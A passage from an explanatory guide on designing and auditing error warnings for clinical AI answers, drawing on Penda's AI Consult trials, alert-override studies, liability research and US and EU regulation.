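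Korom and colleagues also counted visits that ended with an unresolved red alert. At first, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing the alerts made little difference. Penda then began what it calls active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, managers used real cases to show why the alerts mattered, and clinicians learned how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

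The reduction in treatment errors was also larger after active deployment began, at 13% compared with 4% in the first month. Coaching probably explains some of the difference, but Penda had also made the software faster and more reliable by then, and the study can't separate the two effects. Not everyone responded to coaching, and the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end.

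In the first month, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after AI Consult generated several red alerts, which recommended giving oxygen and reassessing the child's breathing. Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts did not always appear on the screen at that stage and the software did not yet record acknowledgements. Before launching warnings, a hospital should confirm that every warning the monitor generates reaches the screen.

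The colours were only a rough guide to quality. The table shows how often physicians found an error in a part of the visit, grouped by the last colour the software gave that part.

| Last colour | Error in tests ordered | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 29% | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 33% | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 31% | 21% | 34% |

For tests, the colour carried no information. For treatment, a third of the visits that ended with a green tick still contained an error. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, so some of these cases are debatable, but a clinician who read the green tick as approval of the treatment would still often have been wrong.

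Several of the researchers work for Penda or OpenAI, and OpenAI funded the study.

### No clear benefit to patients in the 2026 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI Consult improved patient outcomes. The trial ran at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and enrolled 9,691 patients, whose clinicians worked with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

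Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjusted result leans in the tool's favour although the raw rates do not, probably because the groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of patients in the AI group but only 9% in the control group. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but that figure comes from the adjusted odds ratio, and the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

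The trial was too small to settle the question. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from an alert. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed clinicians' notes from 2,000 visits and rated diagnoses and treatment plans higher when clinicians had AI Consult, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for both. Clinicians with and without AI Consult did not clearly differ in how often they prescribed antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure, though these comparisons involved fewer patients.

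### Good alerts that clinicians only partly followed

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49% of them and mostly so in another 42% (92% combined, because of rounding). It rated the advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in about 4%. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%.

Advice to do another test can be safe and appropriate even when the original plan contained no serious mistake, so the 92% doesn't measure flag precision. The panel also judged whether each clinician's decision to follow the advice or not was justified, and found that 71.6% of these decisions were not. Since clinicians completely ignored only 232 of the 1,000 alerts, many of the unjustified decisions must have involved advice that they followed in part.

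Alert fatigue from false alarms can't be the main explanation, because most of the advice was good. Clinicians' comments in the 2025 study suggest other reasons. One clinician complained that the tool kept changing its approach to managing the patient. Another got a red alert for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Others wanted the tool to consider which drugs were available locally.

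The alerts also combined several recommendations. In an example OpenAI published, a clinician had diagnosed tonsillitis and overlooked a blood test that showed anaemia. The alert's recommendations were to reconsider the diagnosis, look for the cause of the anaemia, consider iron tests or questions about diet, and add the anaemia to the treatment plan. The clinician improved the notes by adding iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses, but the final version lists no iron tests.

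Partial compliance matters more for a drug dose. A doctor who lowers cefepime from 6,000 mg a day to 4,000 mg after a warning has responded to it, but both doses were potentially toxic for the patient in the kidney study. If doctors at the example hospital responded to the 40 correct flags a day as Penda's clinicians did to red alerts, they would fully act on about 8, partly act on 23 and ignore 9. They would probably do worse, because 95 false alarms would arrive alongside the correct flags.

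The trial added no incentives to follow the alerts, so active deployment might have improved the response. But more pressure to comply could also lead doctors to follow harmful advice. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes an analysis of almost 1,500 patient visits at Kenyan clinics with a language-model tool. The tool's advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, and clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggested edits to their notes. When they acted on its advice, they were more likely to adopt harmful recommendations than beneficial ones. A hospital should therefore encourage doctors to check flagged answers, and not reward them simply for changing their decisions.

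### When to interrupt the doctor

An interruptive warning is hard to miss, but it takes up the doctor's time even when it is false. A passive warning takes less time and is easier to overlook, but it can still be useful. NPR describes a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, who thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect.

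Tiered alerts did better than uniform ones in older prescribing software too, and a hospital can build tiers from a monitor's score. The example hospital could interrupt doctors only when an answer's score passes the strict threshold from the previous section, and put a passive mark on answers that score between the middle and strict thresholds.

| | Interruptive warning | Passive warning |
|---|---|---|
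| Correct flags a day | 25 | 15 |
| False alarms a day | 19 | 76 |
| Flag precision | 57% | 16% |

More than half of the interruptions would then be right, compared with 30% if every flag interrupted the doctor. But 15 of the 40 flagged errors would get only a passive mark, which some doctors will miss. The choice of warning should therefore also depend on how serious the error could be. A doubtful dose of a dangerous drug can justify an interruption, or a call to the pharmacist, at a score that would not justify even a passive mark on a doubtful publication date.

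A passive mark also needs to look different from other labels on the screen, such as OpenEvidence's letter grades for the evidence behind an answer. If a high grade appears beside a faint error flag, a doctor may take the grade as a sign that the answer is correct despite the flag.

Unflagged answers should not get a green tick, because about 1.2% of them would still be wrong at the example hospital. Penda needed a tick because its checks ran while clinicians worked, and the clinicians had no other way to tell that a check had finished. If doctors need a signal, the message "automatic check finished" is more accurate than a symbol of approval.

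### Before or after the answer

Many AI systems display an answer word by word as the model writes it. A monitor that scores the finished answer can then flag it only after the doctor has started reading, and perhaps after they have seen the dose and closed the window. Penda made the same mistake with its checks at handover.

The simplest solution is to hold back the answer until the monitor has finished. A probe adds almost no delay, because it uses numbers the model has already computed. Repeated sampling takes about as long as generating one more answer if the samples run at the same time. Checking each claim against sources usually takes longer, since it involves a search and at least one more call to a model.

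The delay affects every answer, including the right ones. If the check takes 3 seconds, doctors at the example hospital, who get 1,000 answers a day, will wait a total of 50 minutes a day. At 30 seconds, the total is more than eight hours, and some doctors will go back to an unmonitored chatbot. A hospital with a slow monitor could hold back only answers that give doses of dangerous drugs. If these make up 5% of answers, a 30-second check adds 25 minutes of waiting a day. The software can show the other answers at once and add a warning later if necessary.

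If a warning about cefepime comes late and the doctor has already moved on to the prescribing screen, it has to appear there, because the doctor won't see a mark in the old chat window. If the order has already gone through, the software should alert the pharmacist who will dispense the drug. Both require a link between the question-answering system and the hospital's record software, which a stand-alone product may not have.

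Penda's loop of pop-ups could also happen in a chat. A doctor who closes a warning and asks "are you sure?" will get a new answer, which the monitor also scores. If the new answer repeats the same dose, the software should keep the first warning in place and not raise a second one.

### Marking a claim or the whole answer

Marking the doubtful sentence shows the doctor where to look. CAP Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare* describes VeriFact, a research system that checks an AI-written document statement by statement against the patient's record. Such a check could find a misread creatinine value.

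One disadvantage of marking a single sentence is that doctors may assume the rest of the answer has passed the check. This is a mistake if the monitor checks only some kinds of claim. If it checks only doses, the warning should say so.

If the monitor gives only one score for the whole answer, the software should put the warning at the top, because highlighting a sentence would wrongly suggest that the monitor had located the error. An omission has no sentence to highlight, so if a checker finds that a treatment plan leaves out an essential blood test, the warning should appear where the test belongs in the plan.

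### Giving a reason and naming a check

A reason for a flag helps the doctor judge whether it is likely to be right, but the software can give only a reason that its monitor supports.

| Monitor | What the warning can say about the cefepime answer |
|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden state | This answer is more likely than usual to be wrong |
| Repeated sampling | Five attempts at this question gave three different doses |
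| Second model with sources | The cited page gives this dose for patients with healthy kidneys |

The software should show only the probe's result, without an explanation written by a language model. The probe outputs just a number, so the language model would have to guess the reason for the flag, and doctors might find the guess convincing.

A second model can quote the passage that contradicts the answer and link to it. The doctor can then decide whether the answer is wrong by reading one paragraph. The link should open at that passage, because a doctor with two minutes won't search a 100-page guideline.

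The most useful part of the warning is probably the recommended next step, because a doctor who distrusts the answer can then do a specific check instead of falling back on a first guess. In Njeri's alert, the check was to examine the baby's heart, which took a moment and could show at once whether the concern was real. One check is better than a list of four, since a busy clinician may do the first and skip the others.

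The warning should generally not offer a replacement dose generated by another model. About 4% of the reviewed red alerts at Penda contained advice that was unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and a second wrong dose may be harder to question because it looks like a correction. Linking to the hospital's drug reference instead avoids this problem.

### Two warnings about the same dose

Dosing errors are a realistic case to design for, even in products made for clinicians. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that OpenEvidence gave a dangerously high drug dose in one of the university's tests. Hughes's *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (2026) reports that a tool Doximity built specifically to verify doses outperformed general AI models in the company's own research.

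Suppose a doctor asks for the cefepime dose for a patient who is passing no urine, and the system answers 6,000 mg a day. A poor warning might read:

> Caution: AI-generated content may contain errors. Please use your clinical judgement and verify important information. [OK]

This warning would fit any answer, so doctors will soon stop reading it. It doesn't mention the dose or the patient's kidneys, the doctor has to work out what to verify and where, and the only button closes the warning.

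A better one would read:

> Check the cefepime dose before ordering. The answer gives 6,000 mg a day, but the page it cites gives that dose for patients with healthy kidneys. Your question says this patient is passing no urine. [Open cefepime dosing in kidney failure] [Call the on-call pharmacist]

The first sentence is an instruction, so it still works if the doctor reads nothing else. The next two give a reason that the doctor can check. The warning doesn't state that the answer is wrong, because most flags at the example hospital are false. It also doesn't suggest simply lowering the dose, because a doctor could then settle on 4,000 mg. A doctor who opens the link will find either that the dose is too high or that the flag was mistaken, and in both cases will have a dose from a reliable source.

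If the monitor is a probe, the software can't give that reason. It can still recognise the name of the drug and attach the right check:

> An automatic check rated this answer as more likely than usual to be wrong. It can't tell which part. Before ordering cefepime, check the dose for this patient's kidney function. [Open cefepime dosing in kidney failure] [Call the on-call pharmacist]

For a serious infection, the doctor also needs to know whether treatment can begin during the check. The hospital's pharmacists should decide this in advance for each dangerous drug and state it in the warning. A warning about an urgent drug should not make the doctor wait for permission, because an earlier near-hard stop on prescriptions delayed treatment that four patients needed.

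These wordings are untested illustrations. A hospital can test them by giving clinicians a mix of right and wrong answers with each version of the warning. It should count the errors clinicians correct and the right answers they abandon, since a more alarming warning could easily raise both.

### A separate checker from MDCalc

MDCalc, which has offered decision tools to clinicians since 2005, launched CrossCover in November 2026. The product sits between the clinician and a generative AI application (Yesil, 2026, *MDCalc CrossCover Verifies Clinical Generative AI*). It removes patient-identifying information from the clinician's question before sending it to the AI. A feature called CrossCheck then compares the AI's answer with established medical evidence to catch made-up guidance.

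From this position, CrossCover could check an answer before the doctor reads it, if the check is fast enough. It might also cover general chatbots that a hospital doesn't otherwise monitor, if doctors are willing to reach them through it. But Yesil points out that an external filter adds a step to the clinician's work, and that its value depends on the quality of the medical databases it uses.

MDCalc explains the thinking behind such a product on its blog, where it argues that the confident tone of clinical AI is itself a problem. In *The Trust Layer*, an essay on the same blog, Walker asks for evidence that users can trace and grade, uncertainty they can understand, and errors they can find. He also writes that physicians have "watched EHR [electronic health record] alerts become wallpaper."

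The same could happen to CrossCheck if it raises many false alarms. Yesil's account gives no figures for the share of errors CrossCheck catches or the share of its warnings that are right. A hospital considering it should ask MDCalc for both figures, then test it on its own clinicians' questions before showing them any warnings.

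## Recording overrides and assigning responsibility

When a warning about cefepime appears, the doctor can check the dose, order it anyway, or close the window and do nothing. The hospital needs a procedure for each case and a record of what the doctor did, because its safety team, a licensing board or a lawyer may later ask why a patient received 6,000 mg a day.

### After the warning appears

Ashoo divides checking an AI answer into three steps. The doctor first confirms that the cited source exists and contains the claim, then that the model interpreted the source correctly. The third step is to confirm that the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient. For cefepime, the first step means finding 6,000 mg on the cited page, and the second means noticing that the page gives this dose for healthy kidneys. The third could take an hour, so a doctor with a flagged dose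 should usually skip the model's argument and look up the dose in the hospital's drug reference.

If the reference agrees with the answer, the doctor can go ahead, and if it gives a different dose, the doctor orders that one. A pharmacist's agreement should be required only when the doctor wants to order a flagged dose of a dangerous drug and no reference supports it. If 5% of the example hospital's 135 daily flags concern such drugs, pharmacists would get at most about seven requests a day. The pharmacist should look at the patient's details before hearing which dose the doctor prefers, to make the second opinion more independent. When the patient can't wait, the doctor follows the pharmacists' emergency rule for that drug, and a pharmacist checks the order afterwards.

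The software can record most of this automatically. It should store the question, the answer, the monitor's score, the threshold in force, the wording of the warning and whether the warning appeared on the screen. It should also store which links the doctor opened and, if it has access to the prescribing software, what the doctor ordered. The doctor's note in the patient's record can then be one line, such as "cefepime dose checked against kidney dosing table".

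### When nobody responds

A doctor who closes the chat without responding to a warning may have rejected the answer, found the dose elsewhere or left for an emergency. The software should record "no response" separately from an override. If someone then orders the flagged dose, the software should send the warning to the pharmacist who will dispense the drug.

Sometimes the reviewer doesn't respond. With two pharmacists on duty, the average wait at the example hospital was 5 minutes, so a limit of 15 minutes would allow for busy periods. After that, the software should pass the question to a named deputy and show the doctor a message that nobody has checked the answer yet, with a link to the drug reference. It should not release the unchecked answer, because the doctor could take the delay as a sign that someone had reviewed it.

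### The case for and against requiring a reason

Prescribing software often prompts a doctor who overrides an alert to choose a reason from a menu. One argument for doing the same with error flags draws on guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the bodies that license US physicians. *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) says that a physician who follows an AI recommendation should be ready to give a rationale, and one who departs from it should document why. An error flag conflicts with the AI's answer, so a doctor who follows either one departs from the other and needs to explain the choice.

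Doctors' reasons for overriding flags could also help the hospital improve the monitor. If 20 doctors report that a flagged dose matched the drug reference, the monitor probably has a problem with that drug.

In practice, many of the reasons people enter are useless. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Users selected no reason for 37.7% of them and "physician approved override" for another 43.3%, so about four in five records had no real explanation. Users typed their own reason for 13,461 overrides, but 68% of these entries were nonsense, such as "S" or "Gjgfh", so only about one override in a thousand had an intelligible typed reason.

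A plausible reason for an override is weak evidence of a good decision. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overridden drug-interaction alerts in primary care. Clinicians most often said that they would monitor the patient (43.9%), that they would adjust the dose (16.9%), or that the patient had already tolerated the combination (15.7%), but reviewers judged 158 of the overrides (32%) inappropriate. Clinicians chose "other" 98 times and explained it only 18 times. In six of those explanations, they passed the responsibility on by writing that another clinician had recommended the drug.

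Alanazi and colleagues found that the same three reasons were the most common in Medina, and that 13% of overrides had no recorded reason. When the reason given is "will monitor", a hospital can check whether the monitoring happened only by looking for a later examination or blood test.

Entering a reason takes little time. At ten seconds each, the example hospital's 135 flags would cost its doctors about 22 minutes a day in total. The larger problem is that 95 of those flags are false, and doctors who have to justify themselves to false alarms will probably start typing "S". The hospital could instead require a reason only when a doctor goes ahead with a flagged claim that could cause severe harm, and offer reasons that a reviewer can check:

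- The drug reference gives the same dose.
- A pharmacist agreed.
- The warning doesn't fit this patient.
- Urgent, not yet checked.

The software can check the first reason against its record of the links the doctor opened. The last reason lets a hurried doctor answer honestly and can trigger a call to the pharmacist. This menu of reasons is untested. Only a later review of the cases can show whether the overrides were right.

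### What the doctor, the hospital and the developer control

A doctor who reads a specific warning and orders the dose anyway can be held responsible for that decision. But doctors don't control which errors trigger a warning. If the example hospital chooses the strict threshold over the middle one to reduce false alarms, 15 more errors a day reach its doctors without a warning.

The chosen threshold may be right, but the hospital should be responsible for it, because doctors can't see it on their screens. The hospital should record who approved the threshold, which results from the silent run they used, and how many false alarms they accepted for each error caught. It is also responsible for having enough pharmacists to handle the flags it sends them.

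The developer may know more than the doctor or the hospital, because it can run a monitor on every answer without showing users the scores. Suppose its monitor gave the cefepime answer a 40% chance of being wrong, but the doctor saw only a confidently worded answer. The company might have had good reason to hide the score from the doctor, who could misread it. That reason doesn't apply to the hospital, which could calibrate the scores on its own questions. The hospital's contract should require the developer to supply all scores and announce updates in advance. A developer that refuses should bear more of the responsibility for errors that its scores could have revealed.

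Groups representing healthcare providers told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that tech companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. Developers have the best access to the model, but they need a hospital's help to measure flag precision on that hospital's questions.

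### Professional policy and the objection to it

Under the FSMB's policy, the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for any harm. This is partly because state medical boards have authority over physicians but not over software. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a health lawyer, told Law360 that the policy fits the thinking behind the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 federal law. On that view, the software makes a recommendation, the doctor makes the decision, and the state boards oversee the doctor.

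The policy recognises that some algorithms are too complex for anyone to explain step by step. It still expects the physician to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the AI reached its output, and to explain why following or ignoring that output meets the standard of care. A probe's flag is only a number, so the physician can't interpret how the probe reached it and can only describe the check that followed.

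Ashoo objects that the policy assumes an ability physicians may lack, citing the junior clinicians who missed most of GPT-4o's hallucinations. He adds that the model also generates its explanation of an answer, so a doctor who reviews that explanation may be judging a plausible story. And if doctors have to read the studies and redo the reasoning, the AI saves them little work.

This objection is strong for unflagged answers, where the doctor has no particular reason to suspect an error. It is weaker when a warning names the doubtful dose and links to a reference that the doctor can read in a minute, which makes it fairer to hold the doctor partly responsible. But vague warnings can shift blame unfairly. For example, a hospital that put "verify this answer" on all 1,000 answers a day could claim that it had warned the doctor about every error, although nobody could check that many answers.

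The FSMB may revise its position. In May 2026, the FSMB (2026) announced a workgroup to draft recommendations on AI, especially tools that work with little or no physician supervision. *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026), a joint letter published in July by the advocacy group Public Citizen, objects that clinicians remain liable "while AI health companies seek to avoid equivalent accountability".

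### How mock jurors judge a doctor who disagreed with AI

In a study published in NEJM AI in May 2025, Bernstein and colleagues tested how lay people assign blame. They asked 1,334 US adults to judge an invented lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). One version didn't mention AI. In the other four, an AI system had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned the system's error rates.

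The table shows the share of participants who, without knowing the error rates, held the radiologist liable. The figures come from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, which sells AI for radiology.

| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI found what the radiologist missed | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |

Participants were more lenient when they learned the AI's error rates. When the AI had found the brain bleed, the share who held the clinician responsible fell from 72.9% to 48.8% among participants told that half of the system's positive findings were false. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share fell from half to a third among those told how often its negative results were wrong, according to Medicine@Brown (2025).

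A doctor who overrides a correct error flag is in a similar position to the radiologist whose AI found the bleed. That system's precision was 50%, and the precision of the example hospital's flags is 30%. Jurors who knew the hospital's figure might be lenient too, so the hospital should keep dated records of its flag precision. The evidence is indirect because participants read short descriptions of missed findings on scans and did not sit through a trial about a flagged answer.

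Fear of blame could also lead doctors to follow flags they believe are false, and so abandon correct answers. The experiment did not test how jurors would judge a doctor who did that.

In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up with 282 participants, nearly 75% of mock jurors found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when there had been two reviews. The radiologist made the same error in both cases. A recorded second look may therefore protect a doctor in court. But a hospital could also reduce its legal risk by making doctors click "checked again", even if this prevented no errors.

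### US rules on clinical software

The FDA regulates medical devices, including some software. It revised its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions on 6 January 2026, replacing a version from 2022, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes, and made a minor correction on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but it explains how the FDA interprets the Cures Act. Under that law, software is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

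1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as guidelines or details from a patient's record.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals.
4. It lets them review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

A question-answering tool that cites guidelines to clinicians for non-urgent decisions can therefore fall outside the device rules. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency also doesn't intend to enforce the rules for software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided it meets the other requirements. One of its examples is software that suggests a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic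 use.

Tools for patients remain devices if they give recommendations about a disease, though the FDA's other policies exempt some of these from enforcement. Tools that interpret scans are devices too. Tools intended for urgent decisions are also devices, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. The FDA links this to automation bias, which it expects to increase under time pressure, and cites a single 2004 conference paper. The law firm Frier Levitt notes that the guidance doesn't directly address medical chatbots, so the regulatory status of general products such as ChatGPT is less clear.

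An error flag doesn't by itself satisfy the fourth condition. A warning that quotes the contradicting source helps a doctor review the basis for a dose, but a probe's score alone doesn't. The FDA also recommends that software show what is unknown about a case, such as missing data. A developer's hidden error score seems relevant to that recommendation, but the guidance doesn't mention such scores.

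In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI devices, with a deadline of 19 October. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA's discussion paper would rate software by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The paper changes no policy, according to FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, so the January guidance still applies as of December 2026.

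### EU rules on human oversight

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, detect unexpected performance, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems, so hospitals decide whether to require a second check on a drug dose.

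These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The later date would normally apply to a clinical question-answering tool, if it is high-risk at all.

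Whether an AI tool counts as high-risk depends on the EU's medical device rules. An AI medical device is high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale, which is the case for most decision-support software, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Simple devices that manufacturers certify themselves are not high-risk, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. A general chatbot that its maker doesn't intend for medical use is probably not a medical device, so the duties for high-risk devices wouldn't apply to it even if doctors use it every day. A reference tool for clinicians could be exempt from device rules in the US and still be high-risk in the EU.

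The amendment could also affect monitors. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes a safety function as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and excludes systems that only assist users. A monitor sold to stop wrong doses from reaching doctors seems to fit that description. If it were part of a medical device that needed outside assessment, it might count as high-risk too.

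*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's duty on automation bias will be hard to enforce. It also criticises the Act for focusing on providers and so inadequately covering a system's design and setting as causes of the bias. Awareness of the bias may not be enough to prevent it, since wrong advice misled even the AI-trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial. A hospital can change the setting, for example by giving doctors time to check a flagged dose and a pharmacist to call.

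## Auditing whether the flags help

Once clinicians start seeing flags, the hospital has to check whether the flags are right, whether clinicians respond well to them, and whether decisions or patients benefit. A good result on one of these is little evidence of a good result on the others. The kidney-injury alerts, for example, were almost always right but did not help patients.

### What to measure

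| Question | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Are the flags right? | Flag precision and sensitivity | Expert review of a sample of flagged and unflagged answers |
| Do clinicians respond well? | How often the final decision is right, separately for correct flags and false alarms | Review of what clinicians did after the sampled flags |
| Do decisions or patients benefit? | Wrong decisions, or harm, with flags and without them | A randomised comparison |

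Hospitals more often track override rates, clicks and user satisfaction, because these are easy to collect. None of them is enough on its own to answer any of the three questions. If doctors at the example hospital act on 40 of the day's 135 flags and override 95, the override rate is 70%. The rate would be the same whether they acted on exactly the 40 correct flags, which would be perfect, or on 40 false alarms, letting every flagged error through.

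Which alerts doctors override matters much more than how many they override. In one study reviewed by Poly and colleagues, the odds of a drug injury were about six times as high after an inappropriate override as after an appropriate one.

Software can also miscount overrides. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewed 382 medication alerts from an emergency department in Seoul. The log listed 200 alerts as overridden and the other 182 as followed by a changed order. But according to patients' records, doctors had also overridden at least 155 of those 182. Many had deleted the order and then prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours.

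An alert's acceptance rate can overstate its usefulness. Wright, Schreiber and colleagues (2023), in *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention*, tested alerts that suggested adding a missing diagnosis to a patient's problem list. Clinicians who saw the alerts added the diagnosis 22.1% of the time, compared with 2.3% when the software logged the alert but hid it. At the one health system where the researchers also checked quality of care, measures such as blood pressure control did not differ significantly between the two groups.

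*Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* uses a stricter count that includes only actions such as placing an order. But a doctor who places an order after a warning can still order the wrong dose. Satisfaction is also a poor guide, because a doctor who has stopped checking unflagged answers may be very happy with the system.

### Errors that nobody looks for

Auditing only flagged answers takes the least extra work, since pharmacists or doctors already check many of them. This gives a good estimate of precision but can't find errors the monitor didn't flag. Every error found this way has a flag, so the monitor appears to catch 100% of errors.

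Researchers who study medical tests call this verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But the 5 missed cancers come from a tenth of the people with normal scans, so they represent about 50. Scaling both groups up to full size lowers the estimated sensitivity to 57%.

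The example hospital can make the same correction, as it did after its silent run. In 30 days it collects 4,050 flagged and 25,950 unflagged answers. Reviewers find 59 errors in a random sample of 200 flagged answers and 7 in a random sample of 600 unflagged ones.

- errors caught: 59/200 × 4,050 ≈ 1,195
- errors missed: 7/600 × 25,950 ≈ 303
- sensitivity: 1,195 / (1,195 + 303) ≈ 80%

Each error in the unflagged sample represents about 43 in the whole month. With 7 errors in 600 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 0.6% to 2.4%, or roughly 150 to 620 missed errors, so the sensitivity could be from 66% to 89%. The uncertainty in the 59 matters less, since on its own it would give a range of 76% to 83%.

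The table shows how much a larger sample would help if reviewers kept finding errors at the same rate and spent six minutes on each answer.

| Unflagged answers reviewed | Errors found | Range for sensitivity | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7 | 66% to 89% | 60 hours |
| 1,200 | 14 | 70% to 87% | 120 hours |
| 2,400 | 28 | 73% to 85% | 240 hours |

Doing four times the work roughly halves the range. A hospital that can't spare 240 hours at once can combine four monthly samples of 600, as long as neither the models nor the questions have changed.

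A hospital can also sample more heavily from the unflagged answers that score just below the threshold. At the example hospital, about half of the missed errors score between the middle and loose thresholds, a band that holds only 12% of the unflagged answers. If a quarter of the 600 reviews come from that band, and the hospital scales up the results for the band and for the other unflagged answers separately, the estimate is about as precise as one from 740 random reviews.

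### Keeping the sample fair

The correction works only if the reviewers choose answers at random within each group. Suppose doctors report 5 errors in unflagged answers and the audit team adds them to the sample. The team would then count 12 errors in 605 answers, and the estimated sensitivity would fall to 70%, although the monitor had not changed. The hospital should investigate reported errors but keep them out of this calculation.

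Reviewers also need to judge flagged and unflagged answers by the same standard. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, describe a study of whether patients who can straighten the elbow can safely skip an X-ray. Patients who failed the test were supposed to have an X-ray, and those who passed were to get a phone call about a week later. But 181 patients who passed had an X-ray anyway. Judged by those X-rays, the test was less reliable at ruling out a fracture than the study had reported. A hospital would make the same mistake if a pharmacist checked every flagged dose against a drug reference while the audit assumed that unflagged doses were right unless somebody complained.

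### Comparing flags with responses

To judge how clinicians respond to flags, reviewers can sort each case by whether the flag was right and whether the response was right. Park and colleagues did this with a framework that McCoy and colleagues developed for medication alerts. The table shows their results next to invented figures for the 200 flagged answers at the example hospital.

| Alert or flag | Clinician's response | Seoul, 382 alerts | Example hospital, 200 flags |
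|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 13 | 35 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 24 |
| Wrong | Right | 340 | 127 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 14 |

In Seoul, the reviewers could not judge the response in 6 other cases. They considered 92% of responses appropriate, but in nearly all of these the doctor had ignored a useless alert. When the alert was right, doctors responded well in only 13 of 28 cases. The researchers chose alerts that doctors often overrode, so the figures don't describe medication alerts in general.

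At the example hospital, the 24 cases in the second row are correct warnings that failed. A case in which a doctor lowered a cefepime dose from 6,000 mg to 4,000 mg belongs there, even though the software would record a changed order. The hospital should review the wording and timing of those warnings. In the 14 cases in the last row, doctors abandoned a right answer, so the warning probably needs a better link to a reference. The 127 false alarms in the third row only took up time.

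The hospital can't credit the flags with all 35 cases in the first row, because some doctors would have noticed the error anyway. It needs a comparison without flags to find out how many.

### When reviewers disagree

Reviewers should work in two stages. They first judge the AI's answer without seeing the flag or what the doctor did, much as the internist in the cardiology study judged claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. They open the patient's record only after this, to judge how the doctor responded to the flag. They should not learn the patient's outcome until both judgements are recorded, because a bad outcome makes almost any decision look worse.

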